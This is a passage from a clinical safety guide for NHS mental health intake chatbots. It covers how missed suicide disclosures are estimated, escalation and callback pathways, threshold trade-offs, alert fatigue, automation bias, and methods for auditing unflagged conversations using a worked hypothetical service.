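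Language models can respond differently to the same message, so a 95% detection rate might mean that the software always misses the same 5% of messages, or that it has a 5% chance of missing any message. Running the check twice and flagging anything that either run detects would cut the 25 missed disclosures to about one if the misses are random, but wouldn't reduce them at all if the software always misses the same messages. Testers can find out which it is by repeating each message many times. If the software misses a particular message 5% of the time, they need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

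Once a chatbot is in use, its developers can compare the test results with real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation of Ash, a mental health chatbot that combines the model's own handling of suicide risk with a separate detection system. Ash's developers trained that system on real use instead of examples they wrote themselves. The study used 20,000 real conversations to check the risk estimates from the test set. A new service has no such conversations before launch, so its first likelihood score must be based on the manufacturer's tests, despite their limits.

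The team at the invented service should therefore record a range as well as a rating. In the entry, it could write that the software and the fixed question together will probably miss between 5 and 25 disclosures a year, name the software version and instructions the estimate is based on, and set a date for replacing the estimate with a count from the service's own referrals. If that count is 40, the team has to rescore the hazard, even if nobody has died.

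## Setting up the escalation pathway for people at risk

The escalation pathway is the agreed route from a disclosure to a clinician who acts on it. The invented service's hazard log relies on a named clinician responding to each flag within an agreed time, so the pathway must specify who responds and how quickly.

### From disclosure to phone call

This is the pathway the invented service wrote for weekdays from nine to five. The times are its own choices, not national standards.

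| Step | What happens | Who is responsible | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The software recognises a risk in what the patient types, or the patient gives any answer but "no" to the fixed question about suicide | Manufacturer | Immediate |
| Reply | The chatbot pauses the questionnaire and shows a fixed message with crisis contacts | Clinical lead, who approved the wording | Immediate |
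| Contact details | The chatbot asks for a phone number, where the patient is now and whether it is safe to leave a message | Clinical lead | Before any other question |
| Flag | The software sends the patient's own words to a shared list and alerts the duty clinician's phone | Manufacturer | 1 minute |
| Acknowledgement | The duty clinician opens the flag, or the software alerts the team manager | Duty clinician, then manager | 15 minutes |
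| Call | The clinician talks to the patient about safety and agrees what happens next | Duty clinician | 1 hour after the disclosure |
| No answer | The clinician tries again, then decides with a senior colleague whether to involve anyone else | Duty clinician | 2 hours after the disclosure, or at once if life is in immediate danger |
| Closure | The clinician records the conversation, the safety plan and who is now responsible | Duty clinician | Same day |

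The trigger for escalation determines how much work clinicians have to do. At LWC, a provider that uses Limbic Access, the software flags 12% of incoming patients for risk, according to a promotional article in HSJ. At that rate, the invented service would receive 1,200 flags a year, or 23 a week, but only 475 of the yearly total would be for acute suicide risk. If a clinician needs half an hour to read each flag, phone the patient and write up the call, the work would take 600 hours a year, about a third of a full-time post. A service that has not allocated staff time for this will struggle to meet its one-hour limit.

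The first message should be short and true. The invented service's overnight version reads: "Thank you for telling us. Nobody is reading this at the moment. A clinician will phone you before 10 a.m. If you might act on these thoughts before then, please use one of these contacts now."

In England, those contacts would normally be:

- 999 or the nearest A&E department, if someone's life is in immediate danger;
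- NHS 111, choosing the mental health option, for the local NHS crisis service at any hour;
- Samaritans, on 116 123, for someone to talk to;
- Shout, by texting 85258, for people who cannot safely speak aloud.

Each crisis number should be a link that starts the call or text, because patients use mobile phones to complete 80% of referrals made through Wysa's assistant, according to the company's figures in NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025). *When AI starts sounding like a therapist*, an opinion piece from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), argues that every user should see local crisis numbers. This would also help people whose disclosures the software misses.

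#### When the patient does not answer

Unanswered calls will be routine. In the Sona study, clinicians reached fewer than half of the people who had triggered an alert. A British service may do better, especially if the chatbot tells patients when to expect the call and that the number may appear as "withheld".

If the patient doesn't answer the first call, the clinician's next step should depend on what the patient wrote. If they wrote that they have sometimes felt they would be better off dead, the clinician might send a text, call again that afternoon and contact the GP. If they wrote that they would end their life tonight, the clinician may need to call the emergency services immediately. Police forces in England now generally attend welfare checks only where there is a crime or an immediate risk of death or serious harm, so the clinician must be ready to explain the danger and say where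 the patient is.

NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* says that the duty to share information overrides confidentiality when there is an immediate risk to life. It also warns that contacting other people without careful thought could increase the risk. The chatbot should explain these limits to confidentiality on its first page, before users disclose anything.

An unanswered call should never close a flag. Many services discharge patients who miss appointments if a set number of attempts to contact them fail, and staff may apply the same rule here out of habit. The pathway should keep the flag open until a clinician has spoken to the patient, another service has accepted responsibility, or a senior clinician has recorded a reason for stopping. That record also matters if a coroner later examines the failed callback.

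### Choices the service has to make

#### Stop the conversation or continue it

Stopping the chatbot means a person in crisis doesn't have to finish a form that takes about nine minutes, by Limbic's estimate. It also limits a generative model's output. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* warns that a chatbot's safeguards may weaken in longer conversations.

If a chatbot stops a referral too soon, the service could be left without the person's phone number. Stopping early also penalises people for being honest, since many who apply for therapy have had suicidal thoughts for years and still want to finish their referral. NICE's clinical experts said these products should focus on collecting risk information for clinicians rather than excluding people before an assessment.

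The hypothetical service therefore pauses the questionnaire, shows the fixed message and collects the patient's contact details. The patient can then finish the referral or come back to it later. The software sends the flag either way, and the model doesn't generate unscripted messages about suicide in the meantime.

#### A live handover or a callback

NICE reports that 0.8% of the 17,931 Limbic Access users who gave feedback, or about 143 people, rated the process unhelpful and wrote that they needed immediate human attention. This probably understates the demand, because people who gave up partway are unlikely to have left feedback. The BACP piece proposes a "Crisis Mode" that connects people to human help in real time.

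Live handovers are difficult to staff. Keeping one clinician available for all 168 hours of the week takes about four and a half full-time posts, before holidays and sickness. With 1,200 flags a year, the clinician on duty would receive one about every seven hours. Few services could justify this alone, though several could share a team, or one could offer live handovers only during opening hours. If a service can't guarantee that someone will answer, it is better to promise a callback at a stated time than to leave a suicidal person in a queue. A callback also gives the clinician time to read the patient's record.

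#### The service's own clinician or a crisis line

Showing a crisis number is a useful first step, but it should not replace a call from the service to the patient. A crisis line is open at night, and its staff talk to suicidal people every day. But the patient has to make the call, and the service may never learn whether they did. The service's duty clinician can phone the patient, read the referral and bring the assessment forward.

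The two can work together if the local NHS crisis team agrees to receive flags directly and phone patients itself. This needs a written agreement covering how the team acknowledges a flag and what happens if it is too busy. Without one, the service may assume it has handed the patient over when the crisis team has never seen the message.

#### One national threshold or local ones

Wysa lets each service choose its own criteria for flags, whereas Limbic advertises that its product will "standardise risk identification and signposting". Local criteria can reflect nearby crisis services and staff numbers, but two patients who type the same words in neighbouring areas may get different responses. A short-staffed service can also reduce its workload by raising its threshold, which means it phones fewer people at risk without anyone having to acknowledge it.

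In the Sona study, one person in five scored above zero on the ninth PHQ-9 question. At that rate, a service that flags every score above zero would flag about 2,000 of every 10,000 people referred. Flagging only a score of 3 would cut that number sharply. But the score measures how often a person has had thoughts of death or self-harm, so someone who made a suicide plan last night could score 1 and be missed.

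There is a good case for a national minimum standard, such as a same-day call for anyone who mentions a current plan or intention. Services could flag more than the minimum. NICE's assessment overview suggests that guidance may be needed to reach consensus on triage criteria.

### Cases the usual route does not cover

#### Nights and weekends

Patients often use chatbots when services are closed. NICE's documents show that at Mind Matters, a service in Surrey, 42% of self-referrals arrived between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m. in the year after it introduced Limbic Access, up from 38% the year before. HSJ reports a figure of 40% outside working hours at LWC. If acute disclosures follow the same pattern, about 190 of the invented service's 475 flags a year will arrive when its own clinicians are not at work.

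The invented service's local crisis team has agreed to take these flags. If the team doesn't acknowledge a flag within 15 minutes, the software alerts an on-call manager. A service without such an agreement must tell patients plainly how long they will wait, and deal with overnight flags first when it opens.

The chatbot's message also has to match the hours when staff are available. A promise to phone "within an hour" is false at 4:50 p.m. on the Friday before a bank holiday if the duty clinician leaves at five.

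#### A referral abandoned before the patient gives contact details

Limbic gave NICE figures from four services that had received 15,371 referrals through its chatbot. Another 3,833 people had started a referral but not submitted it. If the first figure counts only submitted referrals, as its breakdown suggests, about one in five people who started a referral did not submit one. Some of them were ineligible, and the chatbot had directed them elsewhere. A further 2,539 people submitted a referral without completing all of it. Limbic Access accepts referrals without answers to the clinical questions, so some of those referrals may contain no answer about suicidal thoughts.

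The controls suggested for the hazard log (an early phone number and an immediate flag) deal with much of this. The first page should also explain that the service may read and act on what people type even if they never press "submit". Wysa's assistant asks for contact details before the clinical questions, which helps. But NICE's documents give different accounts of whether the data reach the patient record after the first set of questions or only once the patient submits all the answers, so a trust should test which happens.

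If someone discloses a risk and leaves without giving contact details, nobody can phone them. The crisis contacts on the screen are then the only help the service can offer, so the chatbot must show them before it asks for a phone number.

#### A patient outside the catchment area

When someone discloses that they are at risk, the chatbot should ask where they are now, because emergency and crisis services need to know and the address of the person's GP is a poor guide. Some patients use online GP practices, and some choose a Talking Therapies service in another area. A student may be registered with a GP near their parents but be in crisis 200 miles away.

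The service that received the disclosure should make the first call, even if it cannot treat the patient. It can then pass the case to a service in the right area, but should keep the flag open until that service accepts the case.

#### A patient aged 16 or 17

Services that treat only adults still need a plan for under-18s, because a 16-year-old may disclose suicidal thoughts to the chatbot before giving their age. NICE's scope for its evaluation says anyone working with under-18s should be trained to do so and know the safeguarding law. The rota must therefore show which duty clinicians have that training, or whom the others can phone.

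NHS England considers involving family or carers key for children and young people, unless there are safeguarding concerns. That exception rules out automatically messaging a parent, who may be the reason the young person is in danger. A clinician should first ask the young person who it is safe to involve. Meanwhile, the chatbot can add Childline (0800 1111) to its crisis contacts.

#### Risk to a child or another adult

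NHS England's guidance says that risks other than suicide, such as harm from or to other people, need different principles and processes from those used for suicide risk. The pathway should involve the service's safeguarding lead and, where necessary, the council's social care team or the police.

Suppose a new mother writes, "I keep thinking about hurting my baby." She might harm the baby, or she may have obsessive-compulsive disorder, which can cause unwanted and frightening thoughts of harming a loved one. Talking Therapies services treat that condition. An automatic report to social services could terrify her and discourage others from speaking up. Unless the message suggests immediate danger, a clinician should talk to her before deciding whether to make a report.

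In cases of domestic violence, the abuser may answer the phone or hear the voicemail, so the invented service's chatbot asks whether it is safe to leave a message. A clinician who has no answer to that question should not mention the disclosure, or even mental health, in a message.

#### A patient the service rejects after a disclosure

A service normally writes to a patient it rejects and sends a copy to the GP. One of NICE's experts said the service usually discharges unsuitable patients to their GP, while another said staff send the referral straight to secondary care so that the patient does not have to start again.

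The second approach is much safer after a disclosure. A rejection letter may take days to arrive, and a person who has just told the NHS they want to die may read it as a refusal of help. The invented service doesn't allow anyone to send a rejection while a flag is open. A clinician must first speak to the patient and find a service that accepts responsibility.

### What Limbic and Wysa say their products do

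NICE's documents give the fullest public account of how the two products escalate risk, but most of it comes from the companies. The table lists the companies' statements.

| | Limbic Access | Wysa Digital Referral Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a sign of risk | The ninth PHQ-9 answer, risk-related words in free text, and whether patients say they can keep themselves safe | Phrases in free text about self-harm or domestic violence |
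| What staff receive | An alert, and a report with a risk level, the PHQ-9 answer and the words the software detected | Flags in the patient record, under criteria the service chooses |
| Whom the chatbot can direct elsewhere | People who are ineligible because of age, GP location or a crisis | People who are ineligible because of age or GP location |
| Who reviews referrals | Clinicians, with "appropriate action" after an alert left to the service | Healthcare professionals review every referral |

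Limbic shows the patient's own words, which is a strength. A clinician who reads "I've written the letters" learns far more than one who sees only a coloured label.

Independent evidence is scarce. The University of Liverpool team that reviewed the evidence for NICE found none that quantified the products' possible harms, but this does not show that the products are harmless. According to HSJ's article, Limbic and LWC developed a signposting process that "ensures urgent cases are prioritised immediately". A trust would need data on response times and outcomes to judge that claim.

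One NHS service that uses Limbic Access lets the chatbot direct people elsewhere only because of age or risk, and staff review everyone else. An expert from the service reported that the chatbot had redirected 664 referrals since its launch, against a total of 3,301, and that this had saved a triage clinician from reading them. The expert didn't say how many of the 664 involved risk. But some people in immediate crisis may have received a list of contacts and no call, because no clinician at the service had read what they wrote.

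This seems to conflict with the companies' assurance to NICE's committee that their products do not automatically exclude users. Both accounts could be accurate if Limbic leaves the decision to each service, or does not count redirection as exclusion. A trust should ask to see the exact settings and require the software to send a flag whenever it redirects someone because of risk.

### Flags and the guidance against predicting suicide

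NHS England's April 2025 suicide-safety guidance applies to all mental health practitioners in England. It describes sorting people into low, medium or high risk as "unacceptable", because suicidal impulses can change within minutes and many people who act on them had no plan to do so shortly beforehand. The Royal College of Psychiatrists welcomed the move away from "tick-box risk assessments" (*New NHSE suicide guidance will "greatly benefit vulnerable people" says RCPsych*, 2025).

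The guidance builds on NG225, NICE's guideline on self-harm. Under NG225, staff should not use scales or overall risk categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge.

Parts of Limbic Access, as the company described it to NICE in 2024, fit poorly with this guidance. Its reports could carry a "high/low risk" tag, and the NHS Innovation Accelerator, which promotes new products in the health service, says Limbic Access uses deep learning to "stratify risk patients". The reports also included whether patients said they could keep themselves safe, although NHS England advises against asking, "Can you keep yourself safe?" The question does little to help staff understand the patient, and can put an unacceptable responsibility on the patient. Limbic may have changed these features since, but in July 2025, three months after the new guidance, NICE still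 listed risk levels among the contents of the product's reports.

A chatbot can flag that a patient has written something a clinician should discuss with them, without predicting the patient's risk. An NHS England reviewer told NICE's assessors that it would not usually be possible to assess risk before the assessment itself, because a clinician does that one-to-one with the patient. On that view, the flag gives the clinician a reason to phone the patient, and the clinician starts assessing safety during the call.

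Someone still has to decide which patient to phone first, and the wording of the chatbot's flags can help. NHS England advises practitioners who raise a concern with colleagues to state their level of concern clearly and give a timeframe, as in "I'm very concerned about their safety today". A flag could likewise read "Call within an hour: patient wrote at 2:10 p.m. that they plan to end their life tonight".

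"Within an hour", "today" and "routine" are deadlines for calling the patient. They would work as high, medium and low risk ratings if staff treated "routine" as a finding that the patient was safe. A deadline expires once the clinician has spoken to the patient, but a "low risk" label can stay in the record for months and discourage the next clinician from asking about risk.

A service can properly use a flag to:

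- bring a disclosure to a clinician's attention in the patient's own words;
- decide whom to phone first;
- remind the clinician at the assessment to return to what the patient wrote.

The service should not use a flag to estimate the chance of suicide, reject a referral or choose a treatment. The absence of a flag is not a reason to skip the discussion of safety.

Hospitals face the same problem with their own software. Calderdale and Huddersfield NHS Foundation Trust's *Self harm and suicide screening changes in EPR* describes how the trust changed the risk screening tool in its electronic records to follow the guidance. Staff still make an initial assessment of anyone they treat for self-harm, but they use it to plan the person's immediate safety. An intake service can take the same approach by removing the risk levels from the chatbot's report and keeping the patient's words, the time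 of the disclosure and the deadline for the call.

### Tests before launch

#### Scripted disclosures

The team should send scripted disclosures through the chatbot exactly as patients will use it, on a phone, with the service's own settings and record system. These tests check the pathway more than the software's accuracy, so they should cover every branch: a plain statement, a hint, a positive answer to the fixed question with no other sign of risk, a 16-year-old, a patient in another city, a threat to a child, and someone who closes the browser straight after disclosing. For each script, the team should write down in advance what the patient should see, who should receive the flag and by when. Someone should also try every crisis link on the screen, since a wrong digit in a phone number will not show up in the software's logs.

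Even if all 20 test flags arrive, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, and the manufacturer's tests have the same kind of limit. The software can send several hundred automatic test flags overnight to check the connection, so staff can concentrate on the steps that need a person.

#### An out-of-hours drill

The drill should take place at an awkward time, such as 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and the people on duty shouldn't know the date beforehand. The crisis team and on-call manager should agree in advance to take part, and the organisers must be able to stop the drill before anyone calls the real emergency services or delays care for a real patient.

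In one drill, a colleague plays a patient who doesn't answer the first call. The team records when the software sent the flag, when someone opened it, when someone first called the patient and what happened next. A second drill can remove something the pathway depends on, such as the duty clinician's phone signal or the record system. This can reveal faults, such as a flag that nobody acts on until Monday, without harming a patient.

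#### A named recipient for every alert

For each type of alert, the clinical lead should be able to name the person (not just "the duty team") who will receive it at any hour of the coming month, and that person's deputy. The lead should phone several of these people to check that they know they have this role, have access to the system and know what to do.

The team should then compare the number of test alerts the chatbot sent with the number that people acknowledged. If the chatbot sent 60 and people acknowledged 58, the service should not open until the team has found the other two.

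## Human review of flagged and unflagged conversations

The named person who receives an alert still has to decide what the patient meant. At the invented service, the duty clinician either confirms a flag, which leads to a phone call within the agreed hour, or clears it and returns the referral to the ordinary queue. Clearing flags saves a lot of time, but if a clinician clears a real disclosure by mistake, the patient is no better off than if the software had missed it.

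### What the reviewer does with a flag

The reviewer starts with the words that triggered the flag, then reads the rest of the conversation. A referral that takes a patient nine minutes to complete takes only a few minutes to read, so an intake service has little reason to rely on a summary. The surrounding text can make a phrase more or less worrying. "This job is killing me" is probably a complaint about work, but "I've sorted everything out" may be a sign of suicide planning if the patient wrote earlier about finding a new home for the dog.

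*Beyond Simulations* describes a user of the chatbot Ash who invented a code of shapes and symbols for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, with colours to show how close they were to acting. Ash's separate detection system missed later messages written only in the code. The chatbot's own model recognised them and gave crisis contacts, presumably because it had the user's earlier explanation of the code. A human reviewer who saw only the latest message would probably have cleared it.

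Patients may write to a companion app for weeks, and nobody can read all of it for every flag. The reviewer needs the full text of the flagged conversation and a way to search the earlier ones. In the Sona study, the model that checked each conversation similarly received summaries of up to five earlier ones as background, but could raise an alert only on evidence in the current one.

The reviewer should clear a flag only if the full text shows that the patient was not describing a danger, and should phone the patient if there is any doubt. Either decision needs a written reason, even one as short as "Read in full, 'killing me' refers to his commute". NHS Resolution's *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* advises organisations to record how staff considered an AI tool's output and why they followed or overrode it. In the Sona study, the system prompted clinicians until they documented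 what they had done, and all 365 alerts ended with a complete record. However, clinicians never reached most of the patients, so the complete records did not mean that the patients were safe.

### False alarms and workload

If the invented service's software also flags 10% of the 9,500 conversations that contain no disclosure of acute risk, it adds 950 false alarms to the 475 correct flags. Staff then have 1,425 flags to review a year, or about four a day, and one in three is correct. These figures exclude any flags from the fixed question about suicide. If reading the conversation, checking the patient's record and writing a reason takes ten minutes per flag, the work takes about 240 hours a year, not including any phone calls.

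Phoning all 1,425 people would take about 710 hours, at half an hour each for the reading, the call and the notes. If clinicians clear the 950 false alarms after reading them and phone only the other 475 people, the total falls to about 400 hours. But if they also wrongly clear 5% of the real disclosures, 24 people at acute risk get no call, almost as many as the software misses. A second clinician could check every cleared flag for five minutes, which would take about 80 hours a year. If that clinician noticed 80% of the mistakes, 19 of the 24 people would get a call.

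It is also too harsh to call some of these flags false alarms. In the second phase of the Sona study, clinicians completed 71 structured assessments after alerts. They found no recent suicidal thoughts or past attempt in 30, recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt but no current suicidal thoughts in 40, and current suicidal thoughts in one. A service that counted only acute risk would classify 70 of the 71 alerts as false, yet 15 people received a safety plan.

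### Moving the threshold

Detection software often gives each conversation a score and flags those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disclosures but also produces more false alarms. The figures below are invented but show a typical pattern.

| Threshold | Disclosures missed | False alarms | Total flags | Share that are real | Reading time a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
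| High | 75 | 285 | 710 | 60% | 118 hours |
| Current | 25 | 950 | 1,425 | 33% | 238 hours |
| Low | 10 | 1,900 | 2,390 | 21% | 398 hours |
| Very low | 5 | 2,850 | 3,345 | 15% | 558 hours |

Each time the threshold is lowered, reviewers need more reading time to find each extra disclosure. Going from the high threshold to the current one takes about two and a half hours of reading per extra disclosure. The next reduction takes 11 hours per extra disclosure, and the last takes 32.

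If one in 1,000 unread disclosures ends in a preventable death, the rate used in the hazard log, moving from the current threshold to the low one would prevent one death in about 67 years. Over that time, the change would require about 10,700 hours of reading, or about six years of one clinician's full-time work. Other people found through the reading would benefit too. A trust could reasonably pay for this or decide that the same hours would do more good on weekend calls.

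Choosing the high threshold instead would halve the reading time but leave 50 more disclosures a year unread. NHS Resolution recommends that organisations govern changes to the thresholds they use to monitor AI tools. A service should govern changes to its flagging threshold the same way, with the clinical safety officer rescoring the hazard before each change.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false alarms may start to respond more slowly or less carefully, which is known as alert fatigue. After ten false flags in a row, it is hard to read the eleventh as carefully as the first. The chance that the next ten flags are all false is about 2% at the current threshold and 20% at the very low threshold.

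Reviewer fatigue can cancel out the benefit of a lower threshold. If reviewers confirm 98% of the real disclosures flagged at the current threshold, the service acts on 466. If the much longer list at the very low threshold tires reviewers and they confirm only 93%, the service acts on 460, even though they read more than twice as much.

Nobody knows how much fatigue reduces the care clinicians take when reviewing chatbot flags. Clinicians in the Sona study handled 365 alerts and found one acute case. Fatigue seems likely in those conditions, but the study did not report whether they became less careful.

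Flags that overstate severity could make the problem worse, because staff will soon ignore emergency markings if most flags carry them. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested general content-moderation software on 516 posts from an online suicide forum that a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels of severity. The software was good at separating the two more severe levels from the two milder ones, but it put too many posts in the most severe level. Giving a language model a clinician's written definition of each level improved the results considerably, which suggests that a manufacturer can reduce overstatement without building a new model.

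### Automation bias

Reviewers can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Omission is the greater danger with a risk flag. A clinician who sees no flag on a referral may ask about suicide more briefly or accept the first "no".

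*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 259 US hospital clinicians were given written cases of patients with breathing failure. On cases that an AI tended to get wrong, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the AI's wrong predictions.

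Another group saw a message that the AI was leaving the decision to them. These clinicians had first ticked a box to confirm that the AI's assessment might still be that the patient had the condition. Even so, they failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% for clinicians without AI. If explicitly leaving the decision to clinicians makes them less likely to act, a missing flag could easily do the same.

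Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Doctors offered error-free suggestions scored 84.9%, while those offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

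Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' decisions, found a milder effect, with clear automation bias in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors worse.

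None of these experiments involved suicide risk or chatbot transcripts, so their percentages do not apply to an intake service. Conditions there may be worse. The mammogram study began with ten correct suggestions to build the readers' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. At the invented service, 8,550 of the 8,575 unflagged conversations (99.7%) contain no acute disclosure, so clinicians will learn from experience to expect no problem when there is no flag. A sensible precaution is for clinicians to discuss safety at the assessment and record what the patient said before checking whether the chatbot raised a flag.

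### How far clinicians agree with each other

Two careful clinicians can read the same conversation and disagree. Researchers measure agreement on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly what chance would produce, and recent results cover almost the whole range.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six trained clinicians rated how safely chatbots behaved in 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians reading each one. Agreement was good, at 0.77. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

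Agreement was lower in other studies. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which covers conversations with adolescents, agreement among three clinicians was 0.55, even after two sessions to align their standards. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of chatbot exchanges, with agreement of 0.31. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports agreement of 0.09 to 0.30 among three psychiatrists who rated 360 AI replies. They disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. Each psychiatrist had a coherent but different view of good care, so adding more raters would not have resolved the disagreement.

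These studies mostly asked whether the chatbot had responded well. A flag reviewer only has to decide what the patient disclosed, and clinicians seem to agree much more on that. Krishnan and colleagues had three psychiatrists sort posts into the four levels of severity using the same written definitions, and agreement was 0.94 to 0.96. They used only 20 posts, and their measure gives credit for near misses. In the Ash study, clinicians agreed on whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm for 332 of 343 conversations.

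A service should give its reviewers specific questions, because "Did the patient mention a method, a time or a preparation?" will produce more consistent answers than "How worried are you?" The service should use the answers to decide how soon someone calls the patient, not to sort patients into the low, medium and high risk categories that NHS England rejects.

Bentley and colleagues also found a reason to be cautious about clearing flags. When clinicians estimated the simulated patient's suicide risk, 59 of their ratings (28%) differed from the level the researchers had intended, and 53 of those were too low. Some of the simulated patients may have failed to convey the intended risk. But real patients also understate their risk in writing, and a phone call gives the clinician a chance to discover this.

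### Why reviewing flags cannot reveal the misses

All 25 missed disclosures are among the 8,575 conversations without a flag, so clinicians will not find any of them by reviewing the 1,425 flagged conversations, however carefully they do it. The service could truthfully report that it had reviewed every flag on time for a year, and that one in three flags was real, even if the software had missed 250 disclosures instead of 25.

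The Sona study has the same gap. Glasner and colleagues report that its detection model caught all 58 test conversations that experts had labelled as containing active suicidal thoughts. Clinicians then reread the available conversations of participants who had reported suicidal thoughts or triggered an alert, and found nothing that the system should have escalated. They did not check the other participants' conversations.

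#### What a random sample can show

A service can look for missed disclosures by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, but the sample may not contain any. Suppose the hypothetical service reads 300 of its 8,575 unflagged conversations, which takes 50 hours. Each missed disclosure has a 96.5% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 25 are left out is 0.965²⁵, or about 41%.

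If the sample contains no misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), where *n* is the sample size. The same limit applied to the manufacturer's test messages. Here it is 1%, or roughly 86 missed disclosures a year, so the service cannot tell whether the software misses 5% of disclosures or 15%.

These figures also assume that readers recognise every disclosure. If they notice only 80%, the chance of finding none rises to 49%.

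To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 25 misses, the service must read about 970 conversations (the *n* for which (1 − *n*/8,575)²⁵ = 0.05), which would take about 160 hours. It would find about three misses, enough to show that they occur but too few to estimate the total usefully. Reading 3,000 conversations would take 500 hours, twice the time the service spends on all its flags. It would find about nine misses and could estimate the total at between 15 and 44.

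Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, show that a modest sample of unflagged conversations can reveal missed errors when errors are more common. They studied a German chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. A separate AI model sorted all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days and rated 1,803 of them "good". Review of the flagged conversations confirmed five critical failures. Neurologists then reviewed a random 100 of the "good" conversations and found four more, all errors about medicines. If that 4% holds for all the "good" conversations, about 72 contained a critical error (plausible range 29 to 177), far more than the five found by reviewing flagged conversations alone.

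#### Better ways to look

Missed disclosures are so rare at an intake service that staff need to look where they are most likely to be.

One place to look for missed disclosures is just below the flagging threshold. In the threshold table, moving from "current" to "low" flags 965 more conversations, which contain 15 of the 25 misses. A random sample of 300 from those 965 would contain about five misses, compared with about one in a sample of 300 from all unflagged conversations. The service still needs a small sample from the rest, because the software scored the other ten disclosures as harmless, and reviewers can learn most from these about what it fails to recognise.

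A second AI detector can narrow the search further. The developers of Ash used another language model to check 20,000 real conversations, and clinicians read the 344 that this model flagged and Ash's own detection system had not. They found 80 conversations with suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the system had missed, although Ash had given crisis contacts in 77 of them. With a stricter filter, clinicians read far fewer conversations for each case they found. For September, they read 276 conversations that the second model had flagged at least once in four attempts, and found 45 cases. For December, they read 68 that it had flagged at least three times in four, and found 35. The 80 are a minimum, because nobody read the conversations that neither system flagged.

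The most informative comparison may be with what clinicians find at the assessment. They discuss safety with every patient anyway, so the service can list unflagged patients who turn out to be at acute risk and read what they told the chatbot. Suppose 15 of the 25 people attend and 12 of them tell the clinician about their risk. If the list has 100 patients, the service can find those 12 in 17 hours of reading. The other 88 either told the chatbot nothing recognisable or became suicidal later. These cases are useful to know about but are not faults in the detection software.

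| Method | Conversations read | Reading time | Misses found, of 25 | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all unflagged conversations | 300 | 50 hours | About 1 | Most misses, by chance |
| Random sample from just below the threshold | 300 | 50 hours | About 5 | Disclosures the software scored as harmless |
| Second AI detector that finds half the misses, with one flag in four correct | 50 | 8 hours | About 12 | Wording that both systems misread |
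| Comparison with assessments | 100 | 17 hours | About 12 | People who never attend |

Comparing the chatbot's flags with clinicians' assessments leaves out people who never attend, some of whom may have stayed away because they were getting worse, or may have died. A service that relies on assessments should also read a sample of unflagged conversations from people who missed theirs. The comparison also fails if clinicians ask fewer questions when there is no flag, because they then miss what the software missed. They can guard against this by recording the patient's answers before looking at the chatbot's report.

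### Who should read the conversations

Clinicians are the best people to review flags. They can judge an ambiguous message and phone the patient straight away, and patients who apply for NHS treatment expect them to read the referral. The main drawback is that reviewing flags takes time away from treating patients. Confidentiality also means that a clinician needs a reason to open a flagged referral, such as being the duty clinician, and recognising a neighbour's name is not enough.

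**Trained non-clinical staff** cost less than clinicians, and in some services they already open the referrals. They can safely pass a worrying conversation to a clinician, but they should not be able to clear a flag. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, wrong AI advice cut the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 18 percentage points, compared with 10 for doctors. The comparison was exploratory, but it gives little reason to expect wrong advice to mislead people with no clinical training any less. These staff need confidentiality training, access only to the referrals they handle, and someone to talk to after reading distressing messages. The record system should log every conversation they open.

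**The manufacturer's staff** understand the software and can spot a fault that appears only once or twice at each service. However, they usually cannot phone a patient, and their employer benefits when fewer misses are counted. *Beyond Simulations* has six authors, four of whom work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. Lange and colleagues dealt with a similar conflict by letting only neurologists with no ties to the developer or the charity behind the chatbot decide which failures were critical.

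The manufacturer's access also raises the hardest questions about confidentiality, because the patient confided in the NHS, not a company. Normally the trust decides how the data may be used and the company handles it on the trust's instructions. If the company wants to read conversations to improve a product it sells elsewhere, it is using them for its own purpose and needs a separate legal justification. Removing names may not make a conversation anonymous, since a patient who mentions their job, their village and how their husband died is easy to identify. NHS Resolution lists data protection impact assessments, transparency notices and data processing agreements among the documents a trust may need if someone brings a claim. These documents should state which company staff can open a conversation, why, and for how long.

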